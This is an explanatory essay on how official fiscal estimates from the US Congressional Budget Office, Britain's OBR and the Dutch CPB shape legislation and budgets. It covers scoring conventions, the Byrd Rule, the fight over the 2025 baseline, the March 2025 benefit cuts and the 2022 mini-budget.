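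Senators can also object that a provision's effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes. An estimate can show how large the effect is, but the presiding officer must rule on whether it is incidental. By custom, the presiding officer follows the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, who, like the estimators, has no right to decide. The remaining two grounds for objection concern changes to Social Security and matters outside the committee's jurisdiction.

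Senators seldom get around the Byrd Rule once someone invokes it. The Congressional Research Service counted 83 points of order under the rule between 1985 and 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part. Senators also rejected 60 of 69 attempts to waive it. The 60-vote requirement for a waiver is permanent, whereas most others like it are temporary, though the Senate extends them from time to time. We can't tell from these counts how often an estimate was decisive, because they cover all six grounds for invoking the rule and leave out provisions that drafters removed in advance because they expected to lose.

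### Conventions that settle a score in advance

A bill's score depends partly on forecasts, such as how many people will claim a benefit, and partly on conventions about what to count. Congress wrote some of these conventions into law, and its budget committees agreed on others with the CBO and the OMB. The conventions can determine how a bill scores before analysts make any forecasts.

For example, the baseline treats expiring benefits differently from expiring tax cuts. Part of the Gramm–Rudman Act still requires the CBO to assume that most spending programmes costing more than $50 million a year will continue after they expire, but no such general rule covers tax cuts. Renewing food stamps on their existing terms is therefore scored as costing nothing, although the CBO's January 2025 baseline included $1.1 trillion for continuing them through 2035, while renewing an expiring tax credit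 is scored at its full cost. The CBO typically also shows what renewing a spending programme would cost under current law, but the official score uses the required baseline.

Sarin argues that the ten-year window discourages investment in children, because most of the economic benefits come after they grow up and start work. She argues more broadly that official scoring works against progressive policies, but the window can help expensive policies of any kind if their costs come late. The CBO can look further ahead, and has done so for anti-obesity drugs and cigarette taxes. Congress also has its rule against long-term deficits. Still, the ten-year total remains the main figure in most debates.

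Some conventions for cost estimates exclude revenue that analysts expect, such as the proceeds of Build Back Better's stricter tax enforcement. Estimates of anti-fraud measures often leave out the resulting savings too. A bill's sponsors may therefore be unable to use this money to offset its cost, even though the Congressional Budget Office may report it separately and would include it in its baseline if the bill became law.

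Forecasts of enforcement revenue warrant some caution. The CBO expected the extra money Congress gave the tax authorities in 2022 to raise $7.1 billion by the end of fiscal year 2024. Clyde argued that the authorities had collected only $1.3 billion. The CBO replied that this figure covered only certain initiatives and that the authorities had not tracked the rest, so it was unclear how far off the forecast was. The CBO had already lowered its projections, partly because of delays in hiring and training auditors.

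The largest dispute is over conventional and dynamic scoring. A conventional estimate includes some responses to a policy, such as more people claiming a benefit, but assumes the size of the economy stays the same. A dynamic estimate also includes changes in the economy and their effects on the budget. For example, a conventional estimate of a childcare subsidy would count the families who claimed it, but not the extra tax from parents who took jobs as a result.

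The choice of which effects to count can determine whether a cost estimate shows a bill increasing or reducing the deficit. *Dynamic Scoring* (Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams, 2024) considers a policy that would admit more highly skilled immigrants. A conventional estimate leaves out the budgetary effect of the larger population. That effect is much bigger than the effects the estimate includes, and it goes in the opposite direction.

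Defenders of conventional scoring argue that dynamic estimates take too long, are more uncertain, and usually add only small effects. They also worry that a more complicated method would damage the CBO's credibility. Elmendorf and colleagues accept that dynamic estimates take much longer and that, for some policies, there is too little research to support them. But they doubt that the added effects are always more uncertain than those the CBO already includes, and they argue that leaving out effects people expect can damage credibility too.

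The House already requires dynamic estimates of very large bills where practicable. In 2024 the threshold was a budgetary effect of 0.25% of national output in any year, or roughly $70 billion to $100 billion. Elmendorf and colleagues checked about 2,700 CBO estimates published from 2019 to early 2024, excluding reconciliation and annual defence bills, and found only one above the threshold. For that bill, the effects added by dynamic scoring were negligible. A threshold based on a bill's total cost can therefore miss smaller bills for which dynamic scoring would make a large difference.

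Standard scores also omit the interest on any extra debt. CRFB's *CBO Scores FY 2026 Reconciliation at $72 Billion* estimates that a reconciliation bill scored at $71.7 billion would add up to $94.1 billion with interest. The CRFB, which campaigns for lower deficits, notes that the total would be much smaller if Congress cut its ordinary spending to compensate. The American Action Forum's *CBO's Score of the House-Passed One Big Beautiful Bill Act* puts the House's version of the 2025 tax law at $2.4 trillion without interest and $3.0 trillion with it. If budget rules counted interest, sponsors would have to find larger savings to offset the same policy.

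### Bills written for a score

Some direct evidence that scores change bills comes from congressional drafters interviewed in a study by Bressman and Gluck. Sarin quotes one who described how staff start with a target figure and "work back and retrofit the policy to the score". Another drafter in the study said that in tax and spending programmes "you live and die by the score". The quotations show that drafters change bills to fit a score, but not how often or by how much.

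President Clinton's 1993 health plan was an early example. It would have required employers to help pay for insurance, mostly through regional purchasing bodies called health alliances. Its designers hoped that competition between insurers would control costs, but they also included legal caps on premium growth, partly because the CBO would not credit competition alone with large savings.

In February 1994 the CBO estimated that the Clinton health plan would add $74 billion to deficits from 1995 to 2000, whereas the administration had promised to reduce them by nearly $60 billion. The CBO also judged that the plan's compulsory premiums should be counted in the federal budget, which helped opponents portray the plan as a vast expansion of government. The plan never reached a vote in either chamber. But small businesses and insurers had campaigned against it for other reasons, and public support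 was already falling, so the plan's defeat is weaker evidence of the CBO's influence than the premium caps are.

Democrats paid close attention to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate when they wrote the Affordable Care Act in 2009 and 2010. President Obama told Congress in September 2009 that his plan would cost about $900 billion over ten years, and he promised not to sign a plan that added to deficits. In March 2010 the CBO estimated that the final legislation would reduce deficits by $143 billion from 2010 to 2019. The main insurance subsidies began only in 2014, so the estimate included just six years of them. The late start improved the estimate, but that may not have been the only reason for it, because the government also needed time to set up the new insurance markets.

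The evidence is stronger for a less prominent part of the Act. In December 2009 senators were considering whether to require insurers to spend at least 90% of premiums on medical care and related activities, or refund the difference. The CBO advised that this, combined with the bill's other rules, would give the government so much control over private insurance that the budget should include all the premiums. That would have made the bill look far larger without changing what anyone paid. Within a week, the Senate's revised bill set the requirement at 85% for large group plans and 80% for others. Insurers also opposed the higher figure, but the timing suggests that the CBO's advice had an effect. The advice concerned how to classify the premiums and didn't involve a forecast of costs.

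Pelosi's refusal in 2020 to tie pandemic relief to the length of the crisis also depended on a CBO scoring convention. If a benefit ends on a fixed date, the CBO counts its cost only up to that date, even if members expect to extend it. If the benefit lasts until unemployment falls, the CBO has to estimate its cost for as long as it expects unemployment to stay high. A benefit tied to unemployment can therefore score much higher, even if Congress would eventually have spent the same amount by renewing one with a fixed end date.

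Philip Rocco gives this scoring problem as Pelosi's reason, which is more direct evidence than timing alone. But Pelosi set the $3 trillion ceiling herself, and the CBO's estimate mattered because she chose not to raise it.

Politicians can also blame a score so that they can drop a provision without saying they oppose it. Elmendorf and colleagues caution that people sometimes blame official estimates for blocking or causing decisions, although policymakers have many other sources of information. For example, Sarin cites commentators who blame pay-as-you-go for the failure of proposals to expand veterans' benefits and health insurance subsidies. Confirming this would require evidence that Congress would have passed those proposals under different scoring rules.

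### Waiting for an estimate

A bill can also stall because it has no score yet. The farm bill, a large package of agricultural and food aid programmes that Congress usually renews every five years, was due for renewal in 2023. That July, members of both chambers complained that slow CBO estimates were preventing the committees from drafting the bill, according to a Politico report that Sarin cites. Congress extended the old law in November. Members also disagreed about farm subsidies and food aid, so the bill might have stalled even with faster estimates.

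The CBO reported a queue of 270 cost estimates in preparation at the end of 2025, nearly all for bills that a committee had approved. It had published 166 in the previous three months. It published 263 in the first quarter of 2026, but the queue still grew to 282 (CBO, 2026). At that faster rate, clearing the queue would take a little over three months, even if no new bills arrived. Bills on concealed firearms and cancer screening were among those waiting at both dates.

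Staffing is one constraint on the CBO, which had about 270 employees in 2025. CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations* requested funding for 285. The cost of some bills is also hard to estimate. In late 2025 Representative Buddy Carter asked the office to prioritise his bill changing how Medicare pays for certain drugs. The CBO replied in January 2026 that it expected to have a range of estimates by late spring. One difficulty was that the relevant price negotiations would not affect those drugs until 2028.

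Congress influences the order in which the CBO prepares cost estimates, and CBO analysts have only limited say in it. By law, the CBO mainly serves committees, with priority for those in charge of budgets, taxes and appropriations, and it helps individual members when it has time. A powerful committee may therefore receive many preliminary estimates of one bill while an ordinary member waits for a first estimate. This gives the chairs of powerful committees some control over which proposals can advance.

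The CBO's record looks better for bills that reach a vote. Its director, Phillip Swagel, told the House Budget Committee that in 2023 the office published estimates for 97% of bills from authorizing committees (which write the laws that set up programmes) before either chamber considered them. But that percentage covers only bills that reached the floor, so it leaves out any bill that died after leaders held it back because its estimate wasn't ready.

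## How official forecasts shape British budgets and Dutch party programmes

Forecasts by the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) affect British budgets because chancellors set themselves a fiscal rule, publicly promise to keep it, and depend on the OBR to judge whether they are on course. If the OBR forecasts more borrowing than the government promised, Parliament can still pass the budget by a simple majority, and no law requires spending cuts. In the US Senate, by contrast, a bill whose estimated cost is too high may need 60 votes. In the Netherlands, political parties voluntarily ask the official forecaster to assess their election programmes.

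### The arithmetic of headroom

The Treasury sets out the fiscal rules in the Charter for Budget Responsibility, and the Treasury Committee notes that successive chancellors have changed them. The main rule now requires a current budget surplus in the financial year 2029-30. The current budget is revenue minus day-to-day spending and depreciation (the wear and tear of public assets), so in effect the government may borrow only to invest. Headroom is the margin by which the government is forecast to meet its rule, in this case the size of the forecast surplus for 2029-30.

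The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the Budget of 28 October 2026, gives these figures. The first three are rounded, so they don't quite add up.

| Forecast for 2029-30 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 1,513 |
| Day-to-day spending | −1,409 |
| Depreciation | −90 |
| Headroom | 14.5 |

If revenue came in 1% below forecast, the government would lose £15 billion and the headroom would disappear. If interest rates were one percentage point higher than expected, borrowing would rise by about £16 billion, with much the same result. Revisions of this size are normal. Since the pandemic, the OBR has changed its forecast of borrowing three years ahead by an average of £18 billion each time, before counting new policies. The typical gap between a three-year-ahead forecast and the outcome has been £34 billion.

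The headroom can depend on which days' interest rates the OBR uses. For the October 2026 forecast it averaged rates over five working days in mid-September. Ruth Curtice, who runs the Resolution Foundation think tank, criticised such short windows in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 17 March. She said interest rates on government bonds had moved enough since the OBR published its spring forecast to undo all the improvement the forecast showed since November.

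Alongside its central forecast, the OBR publishes the chance that the government will meet its main fiscal rule, which it put at 56% in October 2026. The government would need headroom of about £25 billion to raise that chance to 60%, and about £50 billion to raise it to 70%. At the current level of headroom, each extra billion pounds of tax rises or spending cuts therefore raises the chance by less than half a percentage point. Newspapers and politicians nevertheless tend to describe the rule as either met or broken.

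### Writing a budget around a forecast

The chancellor sees the forecast well before settling the budget. On 18 September 2026 the OBR sent the new chancellor, John Healey, a forecast that assumed no new policies. The Treasury replied a week later with a draft package, and on 2 October the OBR told Healey what the package would do to the economy and the public finances. On 9 October the Treasury settled the measures large enough to affect the economy. It sent the OBR its last decisions on 20 October, the day it received a near-final forecast for the public finances, and the OBR completed the forecast two days later.

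These exchanges let the Treasury adjust taxes and spending until the headroom is the size it wants. Congressional staff similarly test drafts on the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), but the British exchanges cover the whole budget at once and follow a fixed timetable.

The OBR also depends more on the government than the CBO does. Government departments estimate what individual measures will cost or raise, and the OBR questions the estimates, asks for changes and certifies the results. In October 2026 the government changed its fuel duty policy after the deadline, so the OBR couldn't certify the estimate and used the government's own figure.

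### The benefit cuts of March 2025

In October 2024 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, published a budget with headroom of £9.9 billion. That headroom had gone by the following March, after higher interest rates and inflation raised the expected cost of government debt. This increase was enough by itself to eliminate the headroom, according to the Institute for Government's *Rachel Reeves's spring statement 2025* (2025). In her *Spring Statement 2025 speech* (2025), Reeves told Parliament that without new measures the current budget would be £4.1 billion in deficit in 2029-30.

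The week before that speech, ministers had announced cuts to health and disability benefits that they expected to save about £5 billion a year. They planned to halve the health element of universal credit, the main working-age benefit, for new claimants, and to make it harder to qualify for personal independence payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The BBC's *Reeves squeezes benefits as 2025 growth forecast halved* (2025) reported that the OBR then said the changes would save less than the government expected, and that the government extended them. Within days, Reeves froze the new, lower health element in cash terms and cut £1 a week from a planned increase in the basic rate.

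The OBR estimated that the enlarged package would save £4.8 billion, close to what ministers had first claimed. The government planned to spend £1.4 billion of this on employment support and on running the new system, leaving £3.4 billion. Reeves also announced £6.1 billion less day-to-day spending and £1 billion more from tackling tax evasion, and the OBR expected her growth policies to improve the public finances by another £3.4 billion. Together these came to about £14 billion, enough to close the gap and return headroom to £9.9 billion.

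Paul Johnson, director of the Institute for Fiscal Studies, an independent research institute, was scathing about this in *Spring Statement 2025* (2025). He noted that the new headroom was within £2 million of the old one and found it hard to believe that this was a coincidence. The typical error in such forecasts is more than ten thousand times larger than this gap. He thought the original benefit cuts were defensible as a response to rapidly rising claims, but he could not see why, if halving the health element had been right one week, halving and then freezing it was right the next. Even after all the measures, the OBR put the chance of meeting the rule at only 54%.

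Johnson blamed the chancellor's choices and said the problem was "not the OBR's fault". He called a £14 billion revision to a forecast five years ahead "nothing special" and said it forced a response only because Reeves had left so little headroom in October. The Institute for Government calculated that the revision was about average for forecasts since 2010. It also said the benefit changes had reached the OBR too late for a full assessment. The government had therefore cut benefits to match a provisional estimate. That estimate depended heavily, for example, on the OBR's assumption that almost half of the people due to lose personal independence payment would find a way to keep it.

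The rule may have shaped defence policy too. Reeves paid for higher defence spending by cutting overseas aid. The main rule counts only day-to-day spending, which made up about £3.2 billion of the aid cut but only £0.6 billion of the defence increase, so the switch improved headroom by £2.6 billion. More than 90% of the new defence money was for investment, compared with about 35% of the existing defence budget. Johnson accepted that this might be the right choice militarily, but he asked whether the fiscal rules had influenced it.

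The extra benefit cuts clearly show a decision changing within days because an official estimate changed. But the OBR did not require Reeves to restore the headroom exactly. She could have let it fall to £9 billion and still met her rule. Parliament was also a stronger obstacle than the forecast. In July 2025 a revolt by Labour MPs led ministers to drop the planned restrictions on personal independence payment, along with much of the expected saving.

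### A larger margin

In March, Johnson had warned of a bigger problem. The OBR expected productivity, the amount workers produce per hour, to grow by about 1.25% a year, although it had recently grown by only about 0.3%. He calculated that if the OBR moved its forecast halfway towards the recent figure, the current budget would be about £20 billion in deficit in 2029-30.

The OBR lowered its productivity forecast that autumn, though only to about 1%. Reeves raised taxes in her November Budget and chose to leave headroom of £22 billion, more than double the previous amount. By October 2026 the headroom had fallen to £15 billion. The OBR breaks down the change as follows, again in rounded figures.

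| Headroom in 2029-30 | £ billion |
|---|---|
| November 2025 Budget | 21.7 |
| Changes in the forecast up to March 2026 | +8 |
| New policies up to March 2026 | −6 |
| Changes in the forecast since March 2026 | −11 |
| Policies in the October 2026 Budget | +2 |
| October 2026 Budget | 14.5 |

Most of the £11 billion deterioration came from conflict in the Middle East, which had pushed up energy prices, inflation and interest rates. The government had to pay more interest on its debt, and higher inflation also raised the cost of benefits.

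Healey made little attempt to restore the old margin. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) says the government chose to use some of its headroom to absorb the higher interest costs, and that this is what a buffer is for. If Healey had started with £9.9 billion of headroom, as Reeves did in 2025, the same deterioration would have broken the rule, and he would have had to find savings or abandon his promise. Two budgets under two chancellors can't show how much of the difference came from the larger margin, but the arithmetic suggests it mattered a good deal.

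Even so, £15 billion is only about half the average headroom that chancellors have kept since 2010, so a typical forecast revision could remove it.

### Meeting the rule on paper

Because the main rule applies to one future year, a government can meet it by borrowing more now and promising restraint later. The measures in the October 2026 Budget add £8 billion to borrowing in 2026-27 and £4 billion the year after. They start to reduce borrowing in 2029-30, the year the rule applies to. Alencar (2026) reports in *Healey faces ‘£11bn hole’ as growth slashed and inflation to rise* that Tom Josephs, one of the three people who lead the OBR, called this "a bit of a pattern" when City AM asked him about it.

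The OBR's forecasts support his point. In October 2024 the OBR expected the current budget to move into surplus in 2027-28. By November 2025 the date had slipped to 2028-29, and by October 2026 to 2029-30. Despite these delays, the chancellor was on course to meet the rule at each budget. Some of the delay came from economic shocks and some from decisions to postpone tax rises or spending restraint.

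The OBR has to base its forecast on the government's stated policy, even if past experience suggests the government won't carry it out. For example, chancellors have repeatedly cancelled planned increases in fuel duty. The October 2026 forecast assumes that the next increases will go ahead. Without them, headroom would be £10 billion instead of £15 billion. The OBR also estimates that the government would need to add £11 billion to its spending plans for 2031-32 to avoid real-terms cuts to services it has not promised to protect. In 2025, Johnson advised taking similarly tight plans with "an enormous pinch of salt", because past governments had usually topped them up.

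Conventions about economic growth also matter, as they do in Congress. The OBR includes a policy's effect on the economy's capacity in its forecast only if a measure or package would change that capacity by at least 0.1% within five years. Reeves's planning reforms met this threshold in March 2025, when the OBR expected them to raise national output by 0.2% by 2029-30, which helped her restore her headroom. In October 2026 the OBR judged that new employment rights would probably reduce the economy's capacity, but it left the effect out of its forecast because the size was too uncertain. A chancellor can therefore gain headroom from a policy whose benefits are easy to estimate without losing any from a policy whose costs are hard to estimate.

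Some forecasts that a government will break its rules have hardly any effect. The government also has a cap on certain welfare spending, and the OBR expected in October 2026 that spending would exceed the cap and its permitted margin by £3 billion in 2029-30. No formal assessment is due until the first Budget of the next Parliament, and past governments have frequently raised the cap. Healey had staked much less on the cap than on the main rule, so the forecast put him under much less pressure.

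### Whether the OBR is too powerful

Some critics argue that the OBR has acquired a veto over elected chancellors. Lydia Prieg, chief economist at the New Economics Foundation, a think tank, made a version of this argument to the Treasury Committee in March 2026. Economists disagree about many of the numbers that go into a forecast, such as how much public investment raises growth. She argued that choosing a number is therefore a value judgment, even when the OBR picks one from the middle of the published research. She also thought that being responsible for the official forecast made the OBR too cautious about changing its assumptions.

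Prieg would give responsibility for the forecast back to the government and have a panel of perhaps nine experts scrutinise it. The panel's members could disagree in public, and a chancellor would be free to go ahead with plans that had reasonable evidence and some members' support.

Ben Clift, a political economist who has written a book about the OBR, told the same hearing that one person often makes the OBR's central judgments about the economy. He praised the OBR for being open about uncertainty, but said the media ignore its caveats and focus on a single number, which then has a major effect on policy. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, compared the OBR to football's video referee, which can disallow a goal because a striker's toenail was offside. He thought the OBR was doing the job it had been given, and blamed the design of the rules and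 the behaviour of politicians more.

The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (September 2026) rejects the idea that the OBR has overreached. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the forecasts become more important when governments operate on "razor-thin margins", which she attributed to chancellors' decisions. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, took a similar view in *Oral evidence* (2026), given to the committee on 19 May. He said that when leaders of Congress asked him whether they could do something, he used to tell them that of course they could and that it was up to them.

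The contrast between March 2025 and October 2026 supports Hillier, since a chancellor with more headroom had more freedom to let it fall. But extra headroom doesn't answer Prieg's objection. The OBR has to estimate revenue before a chancellor can choose a margin, and its assumptions can matter more than any margin chancellors have recently kept. If productivity grew half a percentage point a year more slowly than the OBR expects, borrowing could be £40 billion higher by 2030-31, or £50 billion lower if productivity grew half a point faster. A chancellor who disagreed with the OBR about productivity would still have to base plans on its figure or reject it in public.

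However, critics who want more money to spend might not benefit from a more accurate forecaster. Curtice told the committee that the OBR's medium-term forecasts have been too optimistic, partly because it overestimated productivity and partly because it had to accept unrealistic spending plans. For years, these errors made it look as if chancellors had more room to spend than they did.

Chancellors could in principle ignore the forecast, but they worry about how lenders would react. After the September 2022 mini-budget, which the government announced without an OBR forecast, borrowing costs rose sharply, and ministers in 2025 still cited that episode when defending their fiscal rules. Chancellors may also find it convenient to have someone to blame. Laura van Geest, who used to run the Dutch forecaster, the CPB, led an external review of the OBR. She told the Treasury Committee that when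 the government has little headroom, the press tends to say the OBR has put it in a difficult position, although the government designed the rules. In her view this is more likely in Britain because the OBR produces the official forecast of the public finances.

### How the CPB assesses party programmes

The Netherlands divides these tasks differently. The government must use the CPB's forecasts of growth, unemployment and interest rates, but it makes its own budget forecast. The CPB also publishes one, and the two usually differ only slightly. A separate body, the Council of State, then judges whether the government has kept to its limits. Suppose the spending ceiling is 200 and the government is heading for 202. The CPB would report the 202 and leave the Council of State to say whether the excess was acceptable. Van Geest thought this division had made her job easier, because the CPB was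 less likely to be seen as responsible for an unwelcome number.

The CPB has more influence before elections. A party that wants an assessment must describe each of its policies in detail, since the CPB can't estimate the effect of a slogan, and the process takes months. No law requires parties to take part, and van Geest described their motives as largely defensive. She reported a Dutch saying that taking part is like playing football against Germany, because a party can lose by doing it badly but hardly ever wins an election through it.

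Parties that take part have a reason to write policies that do well in the CPB's analysis. In the most recent assessment, the CPB replaced some of its decimals with up or down arrows to avoid suggesting too much precision. The parties soon realised that an improvement of 0.1 or 0.2 would earn the same upward arrow as a much larger one. Van Geest cited this when MPs asked about an Institute for Fiscal Studies proposal to replace Britain's pass-or-fail rules with traffic lights. She said that someone would still have to decide where green turns to yellow, and that politicians would aim for that point.

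Parties also complain about what the CPB leaves out. Van Geest said they like to propose spending more on education and then ask why they get no "growth points" for it. Education probably raises productivity, but she considered the evidence too imprecise to put a figure on the effect. A party could still favour the spending for other reasons, but it would get no credit for growth in the published comparison.

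The CPB even helps supply the policies. It publishes booklets called *Promising policies*, in which it estimates the effects of ideas from economic research and public debate. A party that wants more people to work, for example, can look up several tax changes and their likely effects. Van Geest called the CPB "quite influential in that way", and said it tries to include something for every kind of party. This is agenda-setting, because the CPB affects which proposals parties consider before they have written a programme. A party can still propose a policy that isn't in the booklets, but it would have to work it out for itself.

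Assessment may also make it easier to form a government. Dutch parties always govern in coalitions, so they have to bargain over their programmes after an election, and the CPB's figures let them compare policies on the same basis. Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that most of the parties in the government at the time had taken part and had found it easier to agree on a programme. Only one party in the previous government had taken part, and those negotiations had been harder.

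That comparison covers two governments and was made by a former head of the CPB. Another possible explanation is that parties willing to submit detailed plans to an outside body may also be more willing to compromise. In Britain, where one party usually governs alone, assessments of this kind seem to have had less effect. The Institute for Fiscal Studies analysed the parties' plans before the 2024 election, but Yuan Yang, a Labour member of the committee, recalled that its work had not been a big part of the debate. Van Geest's review advised against giving the task to the OBR because people feared it would make the office look partisan.

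Dutch parties can also refuse the assessment and still enter government. All but one of the parties in the previous government had gone without it.

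## When politicians overrule or remove their official advisors

In 2017 Republicans in Congress passed large tax cuts despite an unfavourable budget estimate. In 2025 they extended the cuts, after choosing a baseline that made the extension look free. Neither decision did them much political harm at the time. But in September 2022 the British government announced tax cuts without an official forecast and had to withdraw most of them within a month. An unwelcome estimate can't block a policy by itself. Its effect depends on the rules based on it and on who will punish a politician for ignoring it.

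### The 2017 tax cuts

The Tax Cuts and Jobs Act permanently cut the main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21% and lowered most individual rates until the end of 2025. The Congressional Budget Office's *Cost Estimate for the Conference Agreement on H.R. 1* (2017) put the cost at $1,455 billion over ten years.

The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had said that economic growth would pay for the plan. Congress's own estimators, the Joint Committee on Taxation, calculated that growth would cover only about a quarter of the cost. The committee's *Macroeconomic Analysis of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) estimated that faster growth would bring in $451 billion, but that higher interest rates would add $66 billion to the cost of government debt. The committee published this analysis on 22 December, the day President Trump signed the bill, but it had already produced a similar figure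 for an earlier version.

Republicans didn't need to discredit these estimates, because their budget resolution allowed a tax bill to add up to $1.5 trillion to deficits and reconciliation let them pass it by a simple majority.

The score did affect what they passed. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *JCT Estimates* explains that Republicans made most of the individual tax cuts expire to satisfy the Byrd Rule's limit on later deficits. The CBO therefore expected the law to add $280 billion to the deficit in 2019 but to reduce it by $33 billion in 2027. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), in *Final Tax Bill Could End Up Costing $2.2 Trillion*, estimated that expiry dates and delayed tax rises kept between $570 billion and $725 billion out of the official cost.

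Budget rules had forced Republicans to make some of the tax cuts temporary, and they chose the cuts for individuals. A large tax increase was therefore due at the end of 2025 unless a later Congress prevented it.

### A different baseline in 2025

The Congressional Budget Office usually measures a bill's cost against current law, which would have counted the full cost of extending the 2017 tax cuts. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, instead used a "current policy" baseline that assumed the cuts would continue, so extending them was scored as costing nothing.

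The CBO produced estimates on both baselines. The table shows the effect on deficits from 2025 to 2034. The figures for the tax-writing committee's part of the bill come from the CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), those for the whole Senate bill from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and those for the final law from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

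| Change in deficits, $ trillion | Current law baseline | Current policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Committee's part of the Senate bill | +3.5 | −0.3 |
| Whole Senate bill | +3.3 | −0.5 |
| Law as enacted | +3.4 | −0.4 |

The government would have to borrow the same amount whichever baseline the Senate used. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* estimated that the Senate bill would add more than $3.9 trillion to the debt, including interest, relative to the current law baseline.

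The choice mattered because the Finance Committee's part of the bill could add no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade, and nothing after 2034. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the Budget Committee, asked the CBO about both limits. Its director, Phillip Swagel, replied on 29 June that the part would exceed both on the CBO's own baseline. He wrote in a footnote that it would exceed neither on Graham's.

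The next day the Republican leader, John Thune, raised a point of order against his own party's bill, apparently so that the presiding officer could reject it. According to the Congressional Record (2025), the presiding officer cited section 312 of the Congressional Budget Act, which requires the Senate to measure spending and revenue using the Budget Committee's estimates. He ruled that he would uphold an objection only if the committee said, through its chairman, that the bill broke the rules. The Hill's *Graham claims sole authority to decide if GOP megabill complies* describes the ruling as covering any budgetary objection to the bill. Merkley appealed and lost 53 to 47. Democrats lost another appeal, about deficits after 2034, by the same margin.

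Waiving the rules would have taken 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 senators. By controlling which estimate counted, they avoided having to waive anything.

The two parties disagreed about whether this was new. Graham pointed to a Democratic chairman who had changed the baseline for a farm bill in 2008, and to the extension of earlier tax cuts in 2012. Merkley replied that no chairman had ever done this in reconciliation, and that the 2012 estimate had used current law. Graham also said the Senate parliamentarian had said the baseline was up to him. Democrats had asked for a meeting with her to argue the point, but a committee spokesperson told Deseret News (2025) that section 312 made the meeting unnecessary.

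Some Republicans also questioned the CBO's accuracy. Thune said it had underestimated revenue after the 2017 tax cuts by $1.5 trillion. High inflation in those years also raised tax receipts, so the comparison can't show whether the CBO misjudged the cuts themselves. The Republican strategy didn't depend on this criticism. Mike Crapo, who chaired the Finance Committee, defended the bill by citing the CBO's own estimate on the current policy baseline.

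The 2017 law set the individual tax cuts to expire after 2025, so its score left out most of their cost beyond that year. In 2025, Graham's baseline assumed the cuts would continue, so the estimate used to enforce the budget rules left out that cost too. As a result, Congress never had to fit this large cost within a budget limit.

There is little clear evidence that the choice of baseline hurt Republicans politically. House Budget Committee Democrats' *CBO Confirms the Republicans’ Big Ugly Law Explodes the Deficit* notes that the rating agency Moody's downgraded US government debt in May 2025, partly because of fiscal proposals then before Congress. The downgrade came before the Senate vote and didn't stop the bill. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, but voters had many other things to consider. A more certain disadvantage for Republicans is that a future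 Democratic chairman can cite the same ruling, for example to treat renewing an expiring tax credit as free.

### The British mini-budget of 2022

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been chancellor for less than three weeks, announced tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026-27. He planned to borrow the money. The government had also just promised to hold down energy bills, at an expected cost of about £60 billion over six months.

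The OBR had sent Kwarteng a draft forecast on his first day in office and offered to update it in time for the announcement, but he didn't accept. The law didn't require a forecast alongside every major announcement, so the public had no official estimate of how the plans would affect borrowing.

Chancellors had withheld forecasts before. Chote recounts that Rab Butler stopped publishing them in 1951 and that Reginald Maudling stopped again after a predecessor had resumed. Governments have published them continuously only since 1968. In 1969 Alec Cairncross, the head of the Government Economic Service, said ministers disliked this because a published forecast looked like a plan and exposed the government to criticism for what it had failed to do as well as for what it had done.

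The pound fell to a record low against the dollar on 26 September, days after Kwarteng's announcement. By 28 September the interest rate on 30-year government bonds had risen from under 4% to about 5%, and the Bank of England began buying bonds to steady the market. It eventually bought about £19 billion worth. On 3 October Kwarteng abandoned his plan to abolish the top rate of income tax. The prime minister, Liz Truss, dismissed him on 14 October, and his successor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the other tax cuts three days later. Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

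Economists and politicians still dispute how much the missing forecast contributed. Many critics of the mini-budget argued that refusing a forecast made investors doubt that the government would control its borrowing. Truss and her supporters put more of the blame on pension funds and the regulators who oversaw them. Many funds had used borrowed money to increase their exposure to government bonds. When bond prices fell, they had to raise cash quickly, so they sold bonds, which pushed prices down further. Researchers at the Bank of England later estimated that this forced selling accounted for at least half the fall in prices.

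Forced selling can explain why the fall was so large, but not what started it. The tax cuts are the obvious candidate, although interest rates were rising around the world and the Bank had confirmed the day before the mini-budget that it would start selling some of its own bonds. The effect of the missing forecast is harder to isolate. Rishi Sunak had announced large support packages during the pandemic without new OBR forecasts, and investors had not reacted in this way. A forecast in September 2022 would also probably have shown debt continuing to rise, which might have alarmed investors anyway. Hunt restored the OBR's role and dropped the tax cuts at about the same time, so the recovery that followed doesn't show how much each mattered.

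Investors punished Kwarteng for a policy they distrusted, not for departing from an official forecast, since the OBR hadn't published one. The missing forecast gave them one more reason to distrust the policy, but later governments have treated a missing forecast as dangerous in itself. In 2024 Parliament gave the OBR power to assess very large tax and spending measures even if the chancellor hasn't asked it to.

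### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress on science and technology from 1974 to 1995. Its work could be politically awkward, as in the 1980s, when its studies raised serious doubts about whether President Reagan's planned missile defence system could protect the country. But no budget limit or point of order depended on an OTA report, so members who disliked a report could ignore it.

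They could also close the office without disrupting their own work. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, partly attributes its closure to the conservative wave led by Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House in 1995. Congress stopped funding the office that year but left the law establishing it in place. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter* (2026) points out that Congress could restart the office just by funding it.

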